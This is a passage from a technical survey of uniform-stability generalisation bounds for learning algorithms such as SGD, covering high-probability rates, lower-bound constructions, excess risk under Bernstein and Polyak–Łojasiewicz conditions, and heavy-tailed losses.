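The better 2019 rate was of little use at this sample size. With ε = 1/√n and all constants set to 1, ε log² n drops below √ε only when n exceeds about 200 billion. The bound of Bousquet and colleagues is barely better than √ε at δ = 1/e, and it is worse at δ = 10⁻⁶ because it grows with log(1/δ) rather than √log(1/δ).

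The last two proofs start with the same step. Suppose a model is trained with a fresh example in place of zᵢ, and let gᵢ be its population risk minus its loss on zᵢ, averaged over the fresh example. The model was not trained on zᵢ, so gᵢ has mean zero whatever the other examples are. The average of the gᵢ differs from the gap by at most 2ε. The rest of each proof shows that the gᵢ mostly cancel, since they depend on each other only weakly.

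Bousquet and colleagues average out the other examples in blocks of size 1, 2, 4 and so on. Each of the log₂ n levels contributes the same amount, which is where log n comes from. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen avoid the levels. They first treat the case where every example is a random sign, and reduce it to bounding the average of

(1 + x₁a₁(x)) · … · (1 + xₙaₙ(x))

over all sign vectors x, where aᵢ is small and does not depend on xᵢ. This average has a neat interpretation. For every x, draw a new sign vector whose i-th entry is 1 with probability (1 + aᵢ(x))/2. The average equals the expected number of vectors x that draw themselves, and Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen prove that this number is below a constant for every n. To extend the result to arbitrary data, they pair each example with an independent copy and let a random sign choose between the two.

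### A matching lower bound

The example with loss ½ − (ε/2)Kz does not prove that the term ε log(1/δ) is necessary for bounded losses. The loss stays between 0 and 1 only if |K| is at most 1/ε. A gap of ε log(1/δ) requires |K| to be about √(2n log(1/δ)), so ε can be at most 1/√(2n log(1/δ)). With ε that small, the stability part is no larger than the sampling part.

Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, found a bounded loss that works. Each example has exponentially many random features, each 1 or −1. On rare occasions a single feature equals 1 in at least five-eighths of the training examples. The learner then predicts a lower loss wherever that feature is 1, which is right for the sample and wrong for the population. For large enough n, one such problem has, for every p between 1 and a constant times n, a gap of at least order

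min{ B, εp + B√(p/n) }

with probability at least e^(−p). Setting p = log(1/δ) gives the upper bound of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, apart from constants. In November, *Algorithmic Stability I* gave a second construction for all n and all p ≥ 1, with at most 2ⁿ possible examples.

Both learners are artificial, and neither construction shows that SGD has such a gap. But they do show that any proof using only ε and B must keep both terms. Choosing between a bound on the expected gap and a bound for a single run therefore changes the rate only if ε is below B/√n. When ε is larger, as for smooth convex losses after many passes with constant steps, the stability term dominates and the two bounds differ only by a factor of log(1/δ).

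### The randomness of SGD

These theorems are for deterministic algorithms, but SGD picks its examples at random. Hardt and colleagues define ε as an average over these picks, so with their ε the theorems bound only the average gap over the picks, in which positive and negative values can cancel.

Fixing the order of the examples before seeing the data makes SGD deterministic, but the example used last can then change the loss by 2ηL² if the step size is constant. In the running example (n = 50,000, η = 0.1, μ = 0.01, L = 1), the largest sensitivity is 0.2, whatever the value of n, while the average is 0.004. *Algorithmic Stability I* gives each example its own sensitivity and uses the root mean square instead of the maximum. If SGD shuffles the data, each example's sensitivity is 0.999 times that of the example used after it, and the root mean square is 0.02.

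If SGD samples with replacement, the change in loss only needs to be small in root mean square over the picks. This root mean square is again about 0.02. In 98% of runs, SGD has not used the changed example in the last 1,000 steps, and the two models nearly coincide. In the rest, they can be up to about 0.2 apart. According to *Algorithmic Stability I*, Yuan and Li used this condition in 2023 to bound the absolute gap averaged over the picks. For a guarantee over both the sample and the picks, they had to add a bagging procedure to the algorithm.

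Decreasing step sizes avoid the difficulty. With step size 1/(μt + β), a later use of an example has a smaller initial effect, but that effect has less time to fade, and these two differences cancel. Each use changes the final loss by at most 2L²/(μT). In K shuffled passes, SGD uses each example K times in T = Kn steps, so every sensitivity is at most 2L²/(μn) for any order of the examples.

### Stability and localised covers under the same guarantee

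The stability and localised bounds for strongly convex losses can now be compared directly. Let ε₁ be the average and ε₂ the root mean square of the sensitivities. The proof in *Algorithmic Stability I* shows that the root-mean-square gap is at most

2ε₁ + √(4ε₂² + B²/(4n)).

By Chebyshev's inequality, the gap exceeds 1/√δ times this value with probability at most δ. The table uses n = 50,000, δ = 0.05, B = L = R = 1 and a shuffled order fixed in advance.

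| Steps | Guarantee | Stability | Localised cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, η = 0.1, μ = 0.01 | expected gap | 0.004 | 0.23 |
| | single run | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Constant, η = 1, μ = 0.1 | expected gap | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| | single run | 0.19 | 0.008 |
| 1/(μt + β), μ = 0.01 | expected gap | 0.004 | does not apply |
| | single run | 0.07 | does not apply |

For constant steps, both methods give order 1/n for the expected gap and order 1/√n for a single run, up to logarithms. Park and colleagues also get order 1/√n for the expected absolute gap. The two published results therefore differ in rate only because they give different kinds of guarantee.

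The constants in these bounds depend on the proof method. In the first setting, the stability bound is nearly sixty times smaller than the localised bound for the expected gap, but only slightly smaller for a single run. In the second setting, the localised bound is far smaller for a single run. Its proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to all but a few recent examples, which bounds the fluctuation in terms of B. The stability proof bounds the same fluctuation in terms of the sensitivities, which are large for recent examples.

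Chebyshev's inequality can give a tighter bound than one that grows only like log(1/δ), because its constants can be smaller. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen bound the p-th root of the p-th moment of the gap by 33pε + B√(2p/n). For ε = 0.004 and δ = 0.05, this leads to a bound of about 1.1, while Chebyshev's inequality with the second moment gives 0.07.

### Why excess risk can be smaller than the gap

In mean estimation, most of the gap of a single run came from the variation of the loss between examples at the best parameters w\*. This variation does not affect a comparison of two models on the same examples, so the excess risk can be much smaller than the gap. In general,

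excess risk ≤ optimisation error + gap of f(A(S); z) − f(w\*; z),

so only the difference between two losses needs to be close to its mean. The generalised Bernstein condition says that the variance of this difference is small near the optimum:

Var( f(w; z) − f(w\*; z) ) ≤ C( F(w) − F(w\*) ).

Strong convexity implies it with C = 2L²/μ, because the losses at w and w\* differ by at most L‖w − w\*‖, and ‖w − w\*‖² is at most 2/μ times the excess risk.

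Let r be the excess risk. The sampling error in the difference is then of order √(Cr/n) instead of B/√n. If this were the only term, r ≤ √(Cr/n) would give r ≤ C/n. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, combined this argument with stability. For an algorithm that minimises the empirical risk exactly, their bound is of order

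(ε log n + (B + C)/n) · log(1/δ).

*Algorithmic Stability I* removes the log n here too, so the excess risk of the empirical minimiser is of order L² log(1/δ)/(μn) for strongly convex Lipschitz losses. The losses need not be smooth.

An older approach applies Markov's inequality to the expected excess risk, which is at most 2L²/(μn), and gives a bound of 2L²/(μnδ). The new theorem's bound grows more slowly as δ shrinks, but it has an explicit constant of 1,310, so it is the smaller of the two only when δ is below about 1/7,000.

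Using an approximate minimiser adds L√(2Δ/μ) to the bound, where Δ is the optimisation error. Δ must be of order 1/n² for the total to stay at order 1/n. For non-smooth losses, a projected full-batch subgradient method reaches that accuracy after order n² steps.

### Faster rates when there is little noise

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate Õ(1/n²)*, report excess risk of order log² n/n² for smooth Lipschitz losses under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. That rate cannot hold for all such losses, because the squared loss on a bounded domain satisfies all three assumptions, and mean estimation with this loss has an expected excess risk of exactly σ²/(2n).

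*Algorithmic Stability I* also disproves two of their results as stated. The condition allows many minimisers, but one proof assumes there is only one. Changing one example can move the algorithm from one minimiser to another far away. The theorem on empirical minimisers fails on a constrained domain. In a counterexample where the best possible risk is zero, the excess risk is at least ½ for every sample, although the claimed bound tends to zero.

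The faster rate is possible when the noise is small. Under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition for the population risk, the excess risk is at most ‖∇F‖²/(2μ), so a bound on the gradient gap enters as a square. Let v be the variance of the gradients at w\*, and let ε_g be the stability of the gradient. If the empirical gradient is zero and the variance grows at most in proportion to the excess risk, then for large enough n the bound is of order

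v log(1/δ)/(μn) + (L²/n² + ε_g²) · log²(1/δ)/μ.

It is of order 1/n² if v and ε_g are both of order 1/n. Mean estimation with σ² = 1/n matches this rate, since its expected excess risk is 1/(2n²). For a fixed distribution, however, v does not shrink as n grows, so unless v is zero, the first term eventually dominates and the rate returns to 1/n.

### Losses without a bound

The bounds above on a single run's gap need a finite B to limit the sampling part. Bounded deviation provides a finite B for any regulariser, but not for regression with unbounded noise.

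Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Stability beyond bounded differences*, require only a finite p-th moment. The effect of replacing one example may depend on the two examples involved and has no upper limit, and so may the difference between the losses on two examples. Let ε and B now stand for the sizes of these two quantities, measured by the p-th root of their p-th moment. For fixed p ≥ 2, the gap of a single run is at most of order

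(ε√n + B/√n) · √log(1/δ) + (ε + B/n) · (n/δ)^(1/p).

The last factor accounts for outliers. Among n draws with a finite p-th moment, the largest can reach order (n/δ)^(1/p) with probability δ, and a single loss of that size shifts the average by 1/n of its value. In simulations by Lei and colleagues, the tail of the gap changed from Gaussian to polynomial in this way.

For n = 10,000, p = 4, B = 1 and ε = 1/n, with constants dropped, the outlier term is 0.004 at δ = 0.05, and the rest of the bound is 0.035. At δ = 10⁻⁸, the outlier term is 0.2 and the rest is 0.09. The proof extends the bounded-differences argument, so the bound again contains the factor √n. This factor does not affect the rate if ε is of order 1/n, as it is for strongly convex losses with decreasing steps. With ε = 1/√n, the first term alone is above 1 at δ = 0.05.
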